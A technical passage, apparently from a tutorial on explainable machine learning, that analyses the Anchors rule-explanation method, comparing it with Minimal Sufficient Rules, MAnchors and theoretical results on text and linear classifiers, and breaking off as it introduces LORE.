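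MDLP had the best average rank for all four types of classifier, and deciles had the worst or tied for worst. In predicting which Titanic passengers survived, MDLP reached an F1 of 0.93, compared with 0.42 for quartiles and 0.33 for deciles. Its rules had 2.58 conditions on average, compared with 3.52 for quartiles. Delaunay and colleagues explain that fewer bins lead to less specific conditions, which can cover more inputs. On the adult data, however, quartiles scored 0.98 for every classifier, while MDLP scored 0.96 for two of them and about 0.66 for the other two. MDLP is worth trying when anchors have many conditions, but these results do not justify using it everywhere.

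### Rules without bins

Amoukou and Brunel (2021), in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, use neither bins nor artificial inputs. Their method starts from real records and the predictions that f gave for them. For a set S of columns, it estimates the same decision probability:

SDP(S) = P( f(z) = f(x) | z has the same values as x in S ), with z drawn from the data

Few records match x exactly in several columns, so the method estimates this probability with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. The method considers only the ten columns on which the forest splits most often, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets. It looks for the smallest set whose probability reaches a threshold, for which Amoukou and Brunel suggest 0.9. It then widens the values of x in these columns into ranges by merging neighbouring cells of the forest, which produces a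 Minimal Sufficient Rule. The edges of the ranges come from the splits in the trees, so nobody has to fix them beforehand.

A Minimal Sufficient Rule must meet the threshold at every point inside its ranges, while Anchors only requires the average over the whole region to reach τ. Suppose a rule covers the ages from 31 to 50, all equally common, and its prediction differs from f's for every 50-year-old and for nobody else. Its precision is 0.95, so it is an anchor, although it is always wrong at age 50. A Minimal Sufficient Rule would have to stop at 49.

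Amoukou and Brunel compared the two methods on COMPAS, which concerns reoffending, on a health survey, and on records of employees who stayed or left. The black box was a random forest each time, and they checked the rules on held-out records:

| Dataset | Method | Agreement with f | Coverage | Average number of conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Minimal Sufficient Rules | 0.95 | 0.30 | 1.6 |
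| COMPAS | Anchors | 0.92 | 0.23 | 1.83 |
| health survey | Minimal Sufficient Rules | 0.97 | 0.41 | 1.3 |
| health survey | Anchors | 0.96 | 0.31 | 1.8 |
| employees | Minimal Sufficient Rules | 0.95 | 0.76 | 1.15 |
| employees | Anchors | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

Minimal Sufficient Rules covered clearly more records than anchors did on COMPAS and the health survey, but the two methods were nearly equal on the employee data. There, the average anchor had fewer than one condition, which is possible only if some anchors were empty. The methods differed more in how many very long rules they produced. On the health survey, 89 of 991 anchors had at least four conditions, and the longest had 16. Only 25 of 997 Minimal Sufficient Rules had four or more, and none had more than seven.

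Amoukou and Brunel blame the long anchors on sampling that treats the columns as independent. The mortgage example supports this, since the condition on insurance is necessary for rows assembled this way but not for real records. For the same reason, their method would accept "has a mortgage" as a complete rule and omit the insurance that f requires. The comparison used real records, the distribution Minimal Sufficient Rules are designed for, so such omissions could not count against their method.

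It also gave Amoukou and Brunel's method an unusually good estimator, because the forest that supplied the probabilities came from the black box itself. For another kind of classifier, the forest would first have to be trained to imitate f, and any mistake it made could end up in the rule. Anchors avoids such mistakes but needs many more predictions from f. Amoukou and Brunel recommend their method mainly for data on which tree-based models work well, such as tables.

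## How Anchors searches for a rule

A sentence of twenty words has over a million possible rules, and Anchors can only estimate each rule's precision from a sample of queries to f. At 100 queries per rule, a complete search would need about 105 million predictions for one explanation, which would take 29 hours if each one takes a millisecond.

Anchors examines a small part of all possible rules, draws only inputs that satisfy the rule under test, and makes more queries when the decision is harder. Ribeiro and colleagues rejected the alternative of labelling one large set of altered inputs once with f and searching it for good rules, because the set would have to be too large, especially for text. If each word of a sentence is kept with probability one half, on average only one altered sentence in 1,024 contains a given ten words, so getting 59 sentences that test a rule with those ten words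 would take about 60,000 draws.

### One predicate at a time

The simplest version of the search is greedy and starts from the empty rule. In each round it forms every rule that adds one more predicate of x to the current rule, estimates the precision of each, and keeps the most precise one. It stops when the current rule has, with high confidence, a precision of at least τ.

In the loan model with eight possible applicants, x has high income, low debt and low savings, and the empty rule has a precision of 0.625. The candidates in the first round are "high income" and "low debt", both with a precision of 0.75, and "low savings", with 0.25. Suppose the search keeps "high income". In the second round, adding "low savings" lowers the precision to 0.5 and adding "low debt" raises it to 1.0, so the search keeps "high income, low debt", which is the best anchor in the model, and stops.

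With only three predicates, the search skipped two of the eight possible rules. With twenty, there would be more than a million possible rules, and the search would examine at most 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 of them, plus the empty rule.

The greedy search never computes coverage. It tends to find short rules because it adds predicates one at a time and stops as soon as a rule meets the required precision.

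### Candidates as slot machines

The remaining problem is how many queries to make for each candidate. A fixed number would be too many for an obviously bad candidate and too few to separate two good ones that are nearly equal. Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. Each candidate rule is an arm, and pulling it means drawing an altered input z that satisfies the rule and querying f. The reward is 1 if f(z) = f(x) and 0 otherwise, so an arm's long-run average reward is the rule's precision.

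Anchors needs to identify the best arm with few pulls, a problem known as pure exploration. Unlike a gambler, who wants to win money while learning which machine is best, it doesn't need to maximize rewards along the way, since a query that returns 0 is no worse than one that returns 1. Kaufmann's slides *Minimisation du regret vs. Exploration pure* (2014) illustrate the difference with medical trials. A doctor may want to heal as many patients as possible during the trial, or to find the best treatment for later patients. In one example with six arms, an algorithm for the first aim used 785 of 999 pulls on a single arm. KL-LUCB, an algorithm for the second aim, used 721 of 1,000 pulls on the two arms that were hardest to sort correctly into the good arms and the rest.

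Anchors uses KL-LUCB. For every candidate, the algorithm maintains an estimate of the precision, a lower bound and an upper bound. A round of sampling has three steps:

1. Take the candidate A with the highest estimated precision.
2. Among the other candidates, take the one with the highest upper bound, A′. This is the strongest rival, because it could still turn out to be the best.
3. Draw one input for A and one for A′, query f on both, and update the bounds.

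Sampling stops when the upper bound of A′ exceeds the lower bound of A by no more than a tolerance ε. In the loan model, the upper bound of "low savings" would soon fall well below the bounds of the other two candidates, "high income" and "low debt", so nearly all later queries would go to those two.

An older strategy, racing, draws equally from all candidates it has not yet eliminated. *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection* (Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan, 2013) compares racing with adaptive sampling, which KL-LUCB uses, and reports strong evidence in favor of adaptive sampling.

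### How 59 queries can be enough

The bounds use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. For two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q, it is

d(p, q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The divergence is zero if p = q and grows as they move apart. Suppose f agreed with f(x) on a share p̂ of the N inputs drawn for a rule. The bounds that Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan introduced for this kind of problem are then

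L = the smallest q ≤ p̂ for which N · d(p̂, q) ≤ β
U = the largest q ≥ p̂ for which N · d(p̂, q) ≤ β

The interval from L to U contains every precision reasonably compatible with the sample. The exploration term β sets how cautious the bounds are, and the interval shrinks as N grows.

If f agreed on every input, p̂ = 1 and d(1, q) reduces to ln(1/q), so the lower bound is L = e^(−β/N). With β = ln 20, L reaches 0.95 when N is at least ln 20 / ln(1/0.95) = 58.4, so 59 unanimous queries are enough. As a check, if the true precision were only 0.95, the chance of 59 agreements in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 0.05. A single disagreement raises the required number of queries to 113.

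The 2016 version of the search used Hoeffding bounds, whose width depends on the number of samples but not on the estimated precision. Ribeiro and colleagues applied them to the difference in precision between two candidates. For a single rule, the Hoeffding lower bound is p̂ − √(β/2N), and with β = ln 20 it takes 600 queries to reach 0.95, even when all of them agree. The KL bounds need a tenth of that because results vary little from sample to sample when precision is close to 1. Anchors looks for rules with precision in that range, so it benefits from this more than most applications.

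However, the figure of 59 is too low for the actual search. *Discrete Optimization with Noise* (Garivier, 2016) gives the inequality behind it, the Chernoff bound. If the true precision is q, the probability that N draws give a share of p̂ or more, for p̂ above q, is at most e^(−N·d(p̂, q)). Setting this to δ = 0.05 gives N · d(p̂, q) = ln(1/δ) = ln 20. But the bound applies to one rule and a sample size fixed in advance. KL-LUCB compares many rules and checks their bounds after every draw, so there are more chances for an unlucky sample to produce a wrong result. For example, if twelve candidates each have a precision of 0.95, the chance that at least one of them starts with 59 agreements is about 45%.

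To make the bounds hold for all K candidates and all rounds t at once, Kaufmann uses

β = ln( k₁ · K · t^α / δ ), with α > 1 and k₁ > 1 + 1/(α − 1)

Suppose α = 2, k₁ = 3, δ = 0.05 and there are twelve candidates. If the algorithm samples a rule in every round and f always agrees, the lower bound reaches 0.95 after 358 queries instead of 59. Adding more candidates increases this number only slightly, because the number of candidates enters through a logarithm. With 120 candidates, the lower bound would reach 0.95 after 408 queries.

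### Keeping ten rules instead of one

A greedy search can't undo a bad choice, and it stops at the first anchor it finds even if another has much larger coverage. This happens in the earlier variant of the loan model, where 80% of applicants have high income, 80% have low debt, only 10% have high savings, and x has all three. "High savings" has precision 1, while "high income" and "low debt" each have precision 0.82. A greedy search selects "high savings" and never tests "high income, low debt", which is just as precise and covers 64% of applicants instead of 10%.

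Ribeiro and colleagues therefore used a beam search for all the examples and experiments in the 2018 paper. The search keeps the B most precise candidates of each round and extends each by every possible predicate. To select B rules instead of one, KL-LUCB samples the rule inside the current top B with the lowest lower bound and the rule outside it with the highest upper bound, since these two are the most likely to be wrongly included or excluded.

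After each selection, the search checks which of the B rules are anchors. If τ lies between a rule's lower and upper bounds, the search samples more inputs for that rule until τ falls outside the interval. When a rule qualifies as an anchor, the search keeps it if its coverage exceeds that of the best anchor so far. The search then discards any new candidate whose coverage does not exceed that of the best anchor. When no candidates are left, it returns the best anchor.

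With B = 10, the first round in the loan example keeps all three single predicates and stores "high savings" with its coverage of 10%. In the second round, the search discards "high savings, high income" and "high savings, low debt" because each covers only 8% of applicants. It keeps "high income, low debt", which passes the test and replaces "high savings". The only extension left would cover 6.4% of applicants, so the search ends with the best anchor.

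In this example, the search had to continue after finding the first anchor. Yu and colleagues summarize the algorithm as a loop that returns as soon as any candidate passes, and a program written that way would have returned "high savings".

For twenty predicates and B = 10, the beam search examines at most 1,920 rules, about nine times as many as the greedy search but less than 0.2% of all possible rules. Comparing coverage takes little computation because it needs no predictions from f. Alibi's documentation says the library uses 10,000 altered inputs by default to estimate coverage, while it queries f in batches of 100. Alibi also records the precision and coverage of the shorter rules that led to the final one, so a user can see how much each predicate added. It also returns example inputs that satisfy the rule but that f assigns to another class.

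Ribeiro and colleagues used B = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 in the 2018 paper. They called these values reasonable and left it to later work to test how sensitive the rules are to them. In Alibi, the parameter "tau" is the tolerance ε, and "threshold" is the precision threshold τ. A user who sets "tau" to 0.95 to demand precise rules would instead let the search accept nearly any candidate in each round.

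### What the search guarantees

For the greedy version, the guarantee for one round is

P( prec(A) ≥ prec(A*) − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

where A is the candidate that KL-LUCB selects and A* is the candidate with the highest true precision in that round. For the beam search, the least precise of the B selected rules is, with the same probability, at most ε less precise than the least precise of the true top B. There is also the test against τ, which a rule with too many exceptions should pass only rarely.

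These statements apply only to the candidates in one round. A search with five rounds makes five selections, each with a probability of failure of up to 0.05, so the probability that at least one fails could be as high as 0.25.

The tolerance is also large compared with the differences in precision that KL-LUCB has to detect. At ε = 0.1, it may select a rule with precision 0.90 when another candidate has precision 0.99. If τ = 0.95, only the second rule is an anchor, so a greedy search would go on to add an unnecessary predicate. A beam search will usually keep the better rule among its ten candidates, which is another reason to keep several.

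The final rule is not guaranteed to be the shortest anchor or the one with the largest coverage. The search ranks incomplete rules by precision, so a predicate that is useful only in combination with others may rank too low to be kept. In the loan example, "high income" and "low debt" were kept because there were only three candidates. In a larger model with ten other predicates above 0.82, the beam could drop both in the first round and never form the pair. A larger B makes this less likely but requires more queries. For some classifiers, no single predicate raises the precision at all, so the ranking doesn't help choose which ones to combine.

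The search therefore maximises coverage only approximately, although it checks precision with some care. Within the limits of D, the reported precision is more reliable than the claim that no wider rule exists. The exception is when no candidate passes the precision test, because Alibi then returns the failed candidate with the highest coverage.

### When the number of queries explodes

The cost of choosing between two rules depends mainly on how close their precisions are. Kaufmann gives a lower limit on the average number of samples for any algorithm that identifies the best arms with probability 1 − δ whatever the true averages are. For two candidates with precisions p₁ > p₂, the limit is

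( 1/d(p₁, p₂) + 1/d(p₂, p₁) ) · ln(1/(2δ))

At δ = 0.05, distinguishing a precision of 0.90 from one of 0.70 takes at least 35 queries on average. For 0.90 and 0.89, the minimum is about 8,650. If the two precisions are equal, no number of queries can distinguish them.

The tolerance ε exists for such cases. "High income" and "low debt" in the first loan model both have a precision of exactly 0.75, so KL-LUCB can stop only when both intervals are narrow enough that the difference between the bounds is at most ε. Even with the optimistic β = ln 20, this takes about 450 queries for each rule at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.01 it takes about 45,000, because an interval ten times narrower needs a hundred times as many samples. *Pure Exploration in Infinitely-Armed Bandit Models with Fixed-Confidence* (2018), which adapts KL-LUCB to an unlimited supply of arms, has the same dependence on ε in its bound on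 the number of samples. Each group of arms contributes at most 2/ε² to the main factor in that bound, and this limit is 200 at ε = 0.1 and 20,000 at ε = 0.01.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that KL-LUCB can need very many samples in pathological cases. They suggest increasing ε or δ or capping the number of samples. Each change weakens the guarantee, though a larger ε does little harm when the candidates are almost equally precise.

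The test against τ has a similar problem, and ε does not help there. With β = ln 20, a rule on which f agrees 99% of the time passes at τ = 0.95 after about 120 queries. At 97% it takes about 610, and at 96% about 2,660. A rule with a precision of exactly 0.95 could keep the search sampling indefinitely unless the program limits the number of queries. The rules that need the most queries are therefore those that barely pass or barely fail, where the result matters least to a reader.

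The running time is the number of queries multiplied by the time f takes to answer one. Each explanation in Ribeiro and colleagues' 2018 paper took a few seconds to a few minutes to generate. Yu and colleagues report that one explanation can take several hours in some settings. They are particularly concerned with large language models, where each query is slow and may cost money if the model runs on another company's servers.

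### Starting from an old rule

Anchors normally starts its search from the empty rule for every input, even if it has just explained a very similar one. MAnchors, a method by Yu and colleagues, stores and reuses rules. When it explains an input from scratch, it saves a rule from the middle of the search, at a precision of about 0.8. This rule has few predicates, so it is more likely than the finished anchor to suit other inputs.

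For a new input x, MAnchors looks up the most similar stored input. If the similarity is below a threshold, it runs the ordinary search and stores another intermediate rule. Otherwise it adapts the stored rule in two steps:

- The *horizontal transformation* replaces each predicate with the most similar one that is true of x. Suppose the stored rule is "best", from the sentence "This is the best movie that I've ever seen", and x is "He was really nice today and helped me a lot". The word in x closest in meaning might be "nice", so the new rule is "nice". For text, the distances between words come from BERT. For images, MAnchors compares superpixels in a similar way, so that one cat's ears can replace another's. It then uses a small sample to remove predicates that contribute little.
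- The *vertical transformation* continues the usual search from this rule, adding predicates until the precision reaches τ.

Anchors still runs the final test against τ, so a badly chosen starting rule should not lead to an imprecise anchor. It can make the anchor longer, because the search only adds predicates to the starting rule. Any unnecessary predicate that the clean-up does not remove reduces the explanation's coverage.

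Yu and colleagues compared MAnchors with Anchors on income prediction from the adult data, on the sentiment of film reviews, and on photographs from ten categories. They also ran it with Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, on two further text datasets, SST-2 and AG News:

| Task | Model | Anchors, seconds per input | MAnchors, seconds per input | Speed-up | Fewer samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
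| income | random forest | 8.51 | 4.02 | 2.11× | 54% |
| income | neural network | 0.23 | 0.12 | 1.87× | 51% |
| income | boosted trees | 0.18 | 0.10 | 1.76× | 46% |
| sentiment | random forest | 32.10 | 18.92 | 1.69× | 32% |
| sentiment | Llama 3 (8B) | 513.06 | 58.70 | 8.74× | 87% |
| photographs | YOLOv8 | 61.34 | 31.91 | 1.92× | 47% |
| SST-2 | Gemma-2-2B | 269.96 | 59.17 | 4.56× | 78% |
| AG News | Gemma-2-2B | 259.31 | 88.96 | 2.91× | 66% |

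MAnchors is about twice as fast as Anchors for the conventional models, and the speed-up is considerably larger for the language models. Based on the averages, explaining all 2,100 reviews in the Llama experiment one after another would take about 299 hours with Anchors and 34 with MAnchors. For boosted trees, MAnchors saves 0.08 seconds per input, which hardly anyone would notice. It also becomes faster only after some inputs have been explained, though Yu and colleagues found that this took at most 100 inputs per category. It therefore doesn't speed up a single explanation unless its memory already contains rules.

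The rules became somewhat worse. For Llama, precision was nearly unchanged, but average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09 and average length rose 24%, from 4.34 to 5.39 predicates. Yu and colleagues had tuned the two new thresholds for speed while keeping average changes below 10% in coverage and 25% in length, so the increase in length was close to their limit. For Gemma on SST-2, coverage fell from 0.17 to 0.13, so the average rule applies to about a quarter fewer inputs, a drop they describe as modest. A stricter similarity threshold reduces the loss, but more inputs then need the full search.

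Both methods ran with δ = 0.6, which Yu and colleagues call the Anchors default, although the 2018 paper used 0.05. At 0.6, the search requires only 40% confidence that a rule meets the threshold. The comparison is fair in that both methods had the same setting, but the running times are probably shorter than they would be at δ = 0.05, and the speed-ups might also differ.

Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld published a method in 2024 for summarising a whole model through the anchors of many inputs. According to Yu and colleagues, it saves time by lowering the precision requirement and leaving some inputs unexplained. These shortcuts can be sensible for a summary, where one missing rule makes little difference, but they do not help an applicant who wants to know why a bank refused their loan.

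## What Anchors returns when the model's logic is known

We can check whether an anchor contains the words a classifier relies on only if the classifier is simple enough to read. In *A Sea of Words*, Lopardo and colleagues checked this for classifiers that label reviews as positive or negative, partly by mathematical proof and partly by running the released program. They explained only positive predictions.

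### A simplified version of the algorithm

The search in Anchors draws random samples and drops candidates along the way, which makes its output hard to analyse. Lopardo and colleagues therefore studied an exhaustive version that examines every non-empty set of words in the review and uses each set's true precision. Among the sets with precision of at least τ, it picks the shortest, breaking ties by higher precision and then at random.

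Two more simplifications concern the text. The perturbation distribution D replaces free words with UNK, and the classifier reads a review only through its TF-IDF values (term frequency–inverse document frequency). If a word occurs m times in the review, and N_w of the N reviews in the training corpus contain it, its value is

m · v, with v = ln( (N + 1) / (N_w + 1) ) + 1

The factor v, the inverse document frequency, is larger for rare words. In a corpus of 1,000 reviews, it is about 7.2 for a word that occurs in one review and 1 for a word that occurs in all of them. A TF-IDF classifier ignores word order and treats a word replaced by UNK as deleted.

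The exhaustive version is useful only if it returns roughly what the program returns. Lopardo and colleagues proved that estimated precisions give the same result as true ones, with a slightly stricter threshold, if one rule is clearly the best and the error in every estimate is small enough (below 0.0125 at τ = 0.95). By their formula, a review of 11 words would need about 36,000 altered copies per rule to guarantee errors this small with 95% confidence, far more than the program normally draws.

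The direct comparison is more informative and uses the Jaccard similarity, the number of words two anchors share divided by the number of distinct words across both. Identical anchors score 1, and two-word anchors that share one word score 1/3. On restaurant reviews, which average 11 words, the exhaustive version with estimated precisions and the released program scored 1 for two simple rule-based models and 0.87 to 0.93 for three others. On Yelp reviews, which average 133 words, the simple models again scored 1, but the others scored only 0.68 to 0.75. The theory therefore describes the program well for short texts and less well for long ones.

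### One coin flip per word

To alter a text, the program first draws, for each free word, how many of the n copies will lose that word. It draws this number from the distribution of heads in n fair coin tosses, then chooses that many copies at random. Every possible selection of copies therefore has probability 1/2ⁿ, as if the program had tossed a separate fair coin for each free word in each copy.

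If a word occurs m times and the rule fixes none of its occurrences, the chance that all of them disappear is (1/2)ᵐ. Most of the results below follow from this probability.

Reassuringly, the exhaustive version of Anchors never returns a rule of two or more words if the model ignores one of them, because removing that word shortens the rule without changing its precision. For example, if the model gives "indie" no weight, the exhaustive version never returns the rule containing "good" and "indie". The argument does not cover one-word rules, because the analysis does not admit the empty rule.

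The released program can still return anchors containing words that the model ignores. Lopardo and colleagues ran it 100 times on one review, using a logistic regression whose coefficient for "indie" was zero, and "indie" appeared in four of the ten most frequent anchors. They suspect that when a rule just misses the threshold, the search can add a useless word and the longer rule can then seem to pass because its sample happens to be favourable. A reader of such an anchor would wrongly conclude that "indie" makes the model more likely to classify a review as positive.

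### How "very" disappears

Suppose a classifier f labels a review positive if and only if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the right explanation is the rule with both words, and Anchors finds it. If the reviewer writes "very" several times, the model's logic and the label stay the same.

Under D, the rule {good} keeps "good" in every altered copy, so f changes its prediction only if every "very" disappears. With m occurrences of "very", the precision of {good} is 1 − (1/2)ᵐ:

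| Occurrences of "very" | Precision of {good} | Precision of {very} | Precision of {very, good} | Shortest anchor at τ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | {very, good} |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 | {very, good} |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 1 | {very, good} |
| 4 | 1 − 1/16 = 0.9375 | 0.5 | 1 | {very, good} |
| 5 | 1 − 1/32 = 0.969 | 0.5 | 1 | {good} |

When "very" occurs four times in the review, {good} just misses the precision threshold, so the anchor needs both words. When "very" occurs five times, {good} meets the threshold, and Anchors returns it because it is shorter. The explanation then omits "very", although the model still needs it. In 100 runs of the released program on each version of the review, the anchor usually changed as predicted, with some variation due to sampling.

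The precision of 0.969 is correct. Nearly every altered copy of this review still contains a "very", so "good" is nearly always enough for a positive label. But someone who applies the rule to other reviews will expect a positive label for "The food is good", which f labels negative. The mistake is similar to the one in the mortgage and insurance example, where a rule could omit a condition that D almost always satisfied.

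A stricter threshold only postpones the problem. At τ = 0.99, "very" disappears at seven occurrences instead of five. Long reviews often repeat words, even if few people write "very" five times in a row. In the Yelp data, some words occurred more than ten times in a review, and one occurred 75 times.

If the model requires more than two words, the precision of a rule is the product of 1 − (1/2)ᵐ over the required words that it omits, where m is the number of times each word occurs. The anchor omits the most frequently repeated words first. If two required words occur five times each, the anchor keeps one of them, because omitting both would lower the precision to about 0.969 · 0.969, or 0.938, which is below the threshold. The model treats the two words identically, and the definition of an anchor doesn't determine which one stays.

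LIME does not have this defect, because it deletes all occurrences of a word together. Lopardo and Garreau (2022) applied both methods to the same simple classifiers in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*. LIME gave "very" and "good" equal weight however often either one occurred. If Anchors also deleted all occurrences of a word together, {good} would have a precision of 0.5 in every row of the table. The defect therefore comes from how the program alters texts, not from the use of rules.

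The same group later proposed another method, FRED, in *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023), and also tested it on models of known logic. FRED looks for the smallest set of words whose removal lowers the model's score by a given proportion. It would not restore "very" here, because it too treats each occurrence separately. Removing one "very" out of five changes almost nothing, while removing "good" is enough to make the label negative.

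### Two routes to the same label

Another classifier labels a review positive if it contains "good" or both "not" and "bad". For a review that contains all three words, the rules {good} and {not, bad} both have a precision of 1, and the exhaustive version always returns {good} because it is shorter.

Lopardo and colleagues find this satisfying because {good} is the smallest sufficient rule, but Lopardo and Garreau are less satisfied. They compared this classifier with one that checks only for "good", and Anchors gave the same explanation for both. A reader can't tell from {good} that the review would have stayed positive without that word. LIME gave weight to all three words, with the most on "good", so its explanation showed that "not" and "bad" also mattered.

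Repeated words can also cause trouble here. If "good" occurs three times and "bad" twice, the rule {not} fails only when all five occurrences disappear, so its precision is 0.969. The exhaustive version would still choose {good}, which is equally long and more precise. The released program does not make this comparison, so it could explain a positive label with the word "not" alone.

### Linear classifiers

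A linear classifier adds up points for each word and predicts a positive label if the total is above zero:

score(z) = c₀ + Σ cⱼ · vⱼ · mⱼ(z)

Here cⱼ is the model's learned coefficient for word j, vⱼ is the word's inverse document frequency, mⱼ(z) is how often the word occurs in z, and c₀ is a constant. Each occurrence of the word adds cⱼ · vⱼ points. Logistic regression has this form.

The score of an altered review is the sum of many small independent contributions, since each free word is either kept or removed, so it approximately follows a normal distribution. The precision of a rule is the area under this curve above zero, which depends only on the curve's centre and width. Fixing a word with positive points moves the centre up by half of those points, because the word would otherwise be kept only half the time. It also makes the curve narrower, because the word no longer varies. Both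 effects are strongest for the word with the most points.

Lopardo and colleagues proved that, under this approximation, the exhaustive version adds words in order of cⱼ · vⱼ, from largest to smallest, until the rule's precision reaches τ, and never includes a word whose cⱼ · vⱼ is negative. The proof assumes that c₀ is not too negative.

In a small example, a review contains four words that add points: "great" adds 5, "good" 3, "fine" 2 and "nice" 1. Each occurs once, and all other words add nothing. The table gives the precision of each short rule for a strict model, which requires more than 3.5 points, and a lenient one, which requires more than 0.5.

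| Rule | Strict model, exact | Strict model, bell curve | Lenient model, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no condition) | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| great | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| good | 0.875 | 0.90 | 1 |
| fine | 0.75 | 0.84 | 1 |
| nice | 0.75 | 0.79 | 1 |

For the strict model, "great" is the only one-word anchor, as the theory predicts. Even with four words, the bell curve approximation is off by less than 0.1.

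The proven limit on the approximation's error is weak. At best, it is 7.15 divided by the square root of the number of different words, and it is larger if some words carry more points or occur more often than others. A review would need more than 20,000 different words to guarantee an error below 0.05. The main support for the approximation comes from simulations, in which Lopardo and colleagues found a close fit for much shorter texts as long as the rule contained at most half of the words.

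The ranking uses the points for a single occurrence. If "tasty" occurs three times at 1 point each and "superb" once at 2 points, "tasty" contributes more to the score, but "superb" enters the rule first because a rule fixes one occurrence at a time.

To test the predicted order, Lopardo and colleagues lowered c₀ step by step, which made a positive label harder to reach. The anchors grew longer, and new words entered in that order. Words with similar points, such as "great" with 207 and "amazing" with 192 in one model, were harder to separate.

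### Why confident predictions give arbitrary words

In a broader test, they trained a logistic regression on restaurant, Yelp and IMDB film reviews, with an accuracy of 85% to 88%. They ran the released program ten times on each review that the model labelled positive, and compared each anchor with the same number of top words in the model's ranking by cⱼ · vⱼ. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.69 for restaurants but only 0.35 for Yelp and 0.32 for IMDB. Among reviews to which the model gave a probability below 0.75, the average similarity was higher, at 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59 respectively.

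The lenient model in the table explains the difference. The review's total of 11 points is so far above the 0.5 it needs that any of the four words is enough. All four one-word rules have a precision of exactly 1, and there is no reason to choose "great" over "nice". A program that picks one at random will match the model's top word a quarter of the time, for an average similarity of 0.25. The more confident the model is, the more words can be removed without changing the label, and the more rules qualify. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, note that the official program is not designed to output the best anchor in such cases.

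Each of these anchors may therefore well be sufficient despite the low overlap, but its words are not necessarily the ones most important to the model. Lopardo and Garreau measured how well anchors match the most important words, ranking words by their total contribution with repetitions included. Anchors scored 0.67, 0.29 and 0.22 on the same three sources of reviews, and LIME did better. LIME's weights are meant to identify important words, so the comparison is little evidence of how well Anchors finds sufficient ones.

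### Neural networks

A neural network isn't linear, but it may be almost linear close to a given input. The gradient of its output, which measures how much the output changes when each input value changes slightly, then acts as a linear model's coefficients would. Lopardo and colleagues conjectured that Anchors picks the words with the largest gradient multiplied by inverse document frequency. They trained networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers, each about 90% accurate, and repeated the test. The table adds the logistic regression for comparison.

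| Model | Reviews | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logistic regression | all positive | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| logistic regression | probability below 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| 3 layers | all positive | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 3 layers | probability below 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| 10 layers | all positive | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 10 layers | probability below 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
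| 20 layers | all positive | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 20 layers | probability below 0.85 | – | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The overlap is substantial, and it is usually higher when the network is less sure, though the Yelp figure for ten layers falls from 0.78 to 0.69 when the limit is lowered from 0.85 to 0.75. Lopardo and colleagues suggest that networks are often extremely confident, which should make their anchors more random and lower the overlap. But the networks have a higher overlap than the logistic regression in eight of the nine comparisons across all positive reviews, so confidence cannot be the whole explanation.

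The result doesn't depend entirely on UNK. When BERT filled the gaps with real words in 50 restaurant reviews, the overlap for the three-layer network was 0.83, though the program took ten times as long and returned longer anchors. All of these networks take TF-IDF values as input, so they cannot distinguish "not bad, good" from "not good, bad". Whether the conjecture holds for models that process words in order, such as an LSTM or a large language model, is an open question. Where it does hold, the gradient gives a similar list of words much faster, but computing it requires access to the model's internals.

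### Tables and images

Lopardo and colleagues left tables and images for later work, and no comparable analysis of Anchors on images seems to have followed. For tables, theorists have studied the same kind of rule under another name. For example, *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) calls a set of features a local δ-sufficient reason if fixing them preserves the prediction with probability at least δ, which corresponds to τ in Anchors.

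Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, obtained the linear result without a bell curve. They considered yes-or-no features that D sets by fair coins, and proved that adding features in order of their contribution to the prediction always gives the smallest possible rule. In their example, a model with five features predicts 1 if

5x₁ + x₂ − 3x₃ + 2x₄ − x₅ ≥ 5

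and the input is (1, 0, 0, 1, 1). The empty rule has a precision of 1/4. Fixing x₁ = 1 raises it to 1/2, adding x₃ = 0 raises it to 7/8, and adding x₄ = 1 raises it to 1. No other rule with two features does better than 7/8.

Binary features in real data are rarely split evenly between 0 and 1, and the proof fails if their probabilities differ. Suppose a model approves an applicant if 3a + 2b ≥ 5, which requires both a = 1 and b = 1. Under D, a and b are independent, with a = 1 for 99% of applicants and b = 1 for half. For an applicant with both, the rule "a = 1" has precision 0.5 and the rule "b = 1" has precision 0.99. The best anchor omits a, even though it has the larger weight, for the same reason that "very" disappeared.

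Decision trees are harder still, even with fair coins. Subercaseaux and colleagues report that *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proved that no algorithm can find the smallest such rule in polynomial time for every tree unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. A person can follow a prediction through a tree by hand, but computing the shortest rule for it may take far too long.

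## Reading a rule off a decision tree fitted around the input

LORE generates synthetic inputs around x, fits a small decision tree g to f's predictions on them, and takes its rule from the path that x follows through g. It therefore does not need to search through combinations of predicates.

A small tree can copy f near x only if f is simple there. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues, 2018), written by a group that includes everyone behind LORE, defends this assumption with an argument about overfitting. If the boundary between the classes were complicated around every training example, f would probably have fitted noise and would do badly on new cases. The argument makes it unlikely that f is complicated everywhere, but f may still be complicated near a particular applicant, because a classifier can be accurate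 overall and erratic around a few borderline cases.

### Two genetic searches

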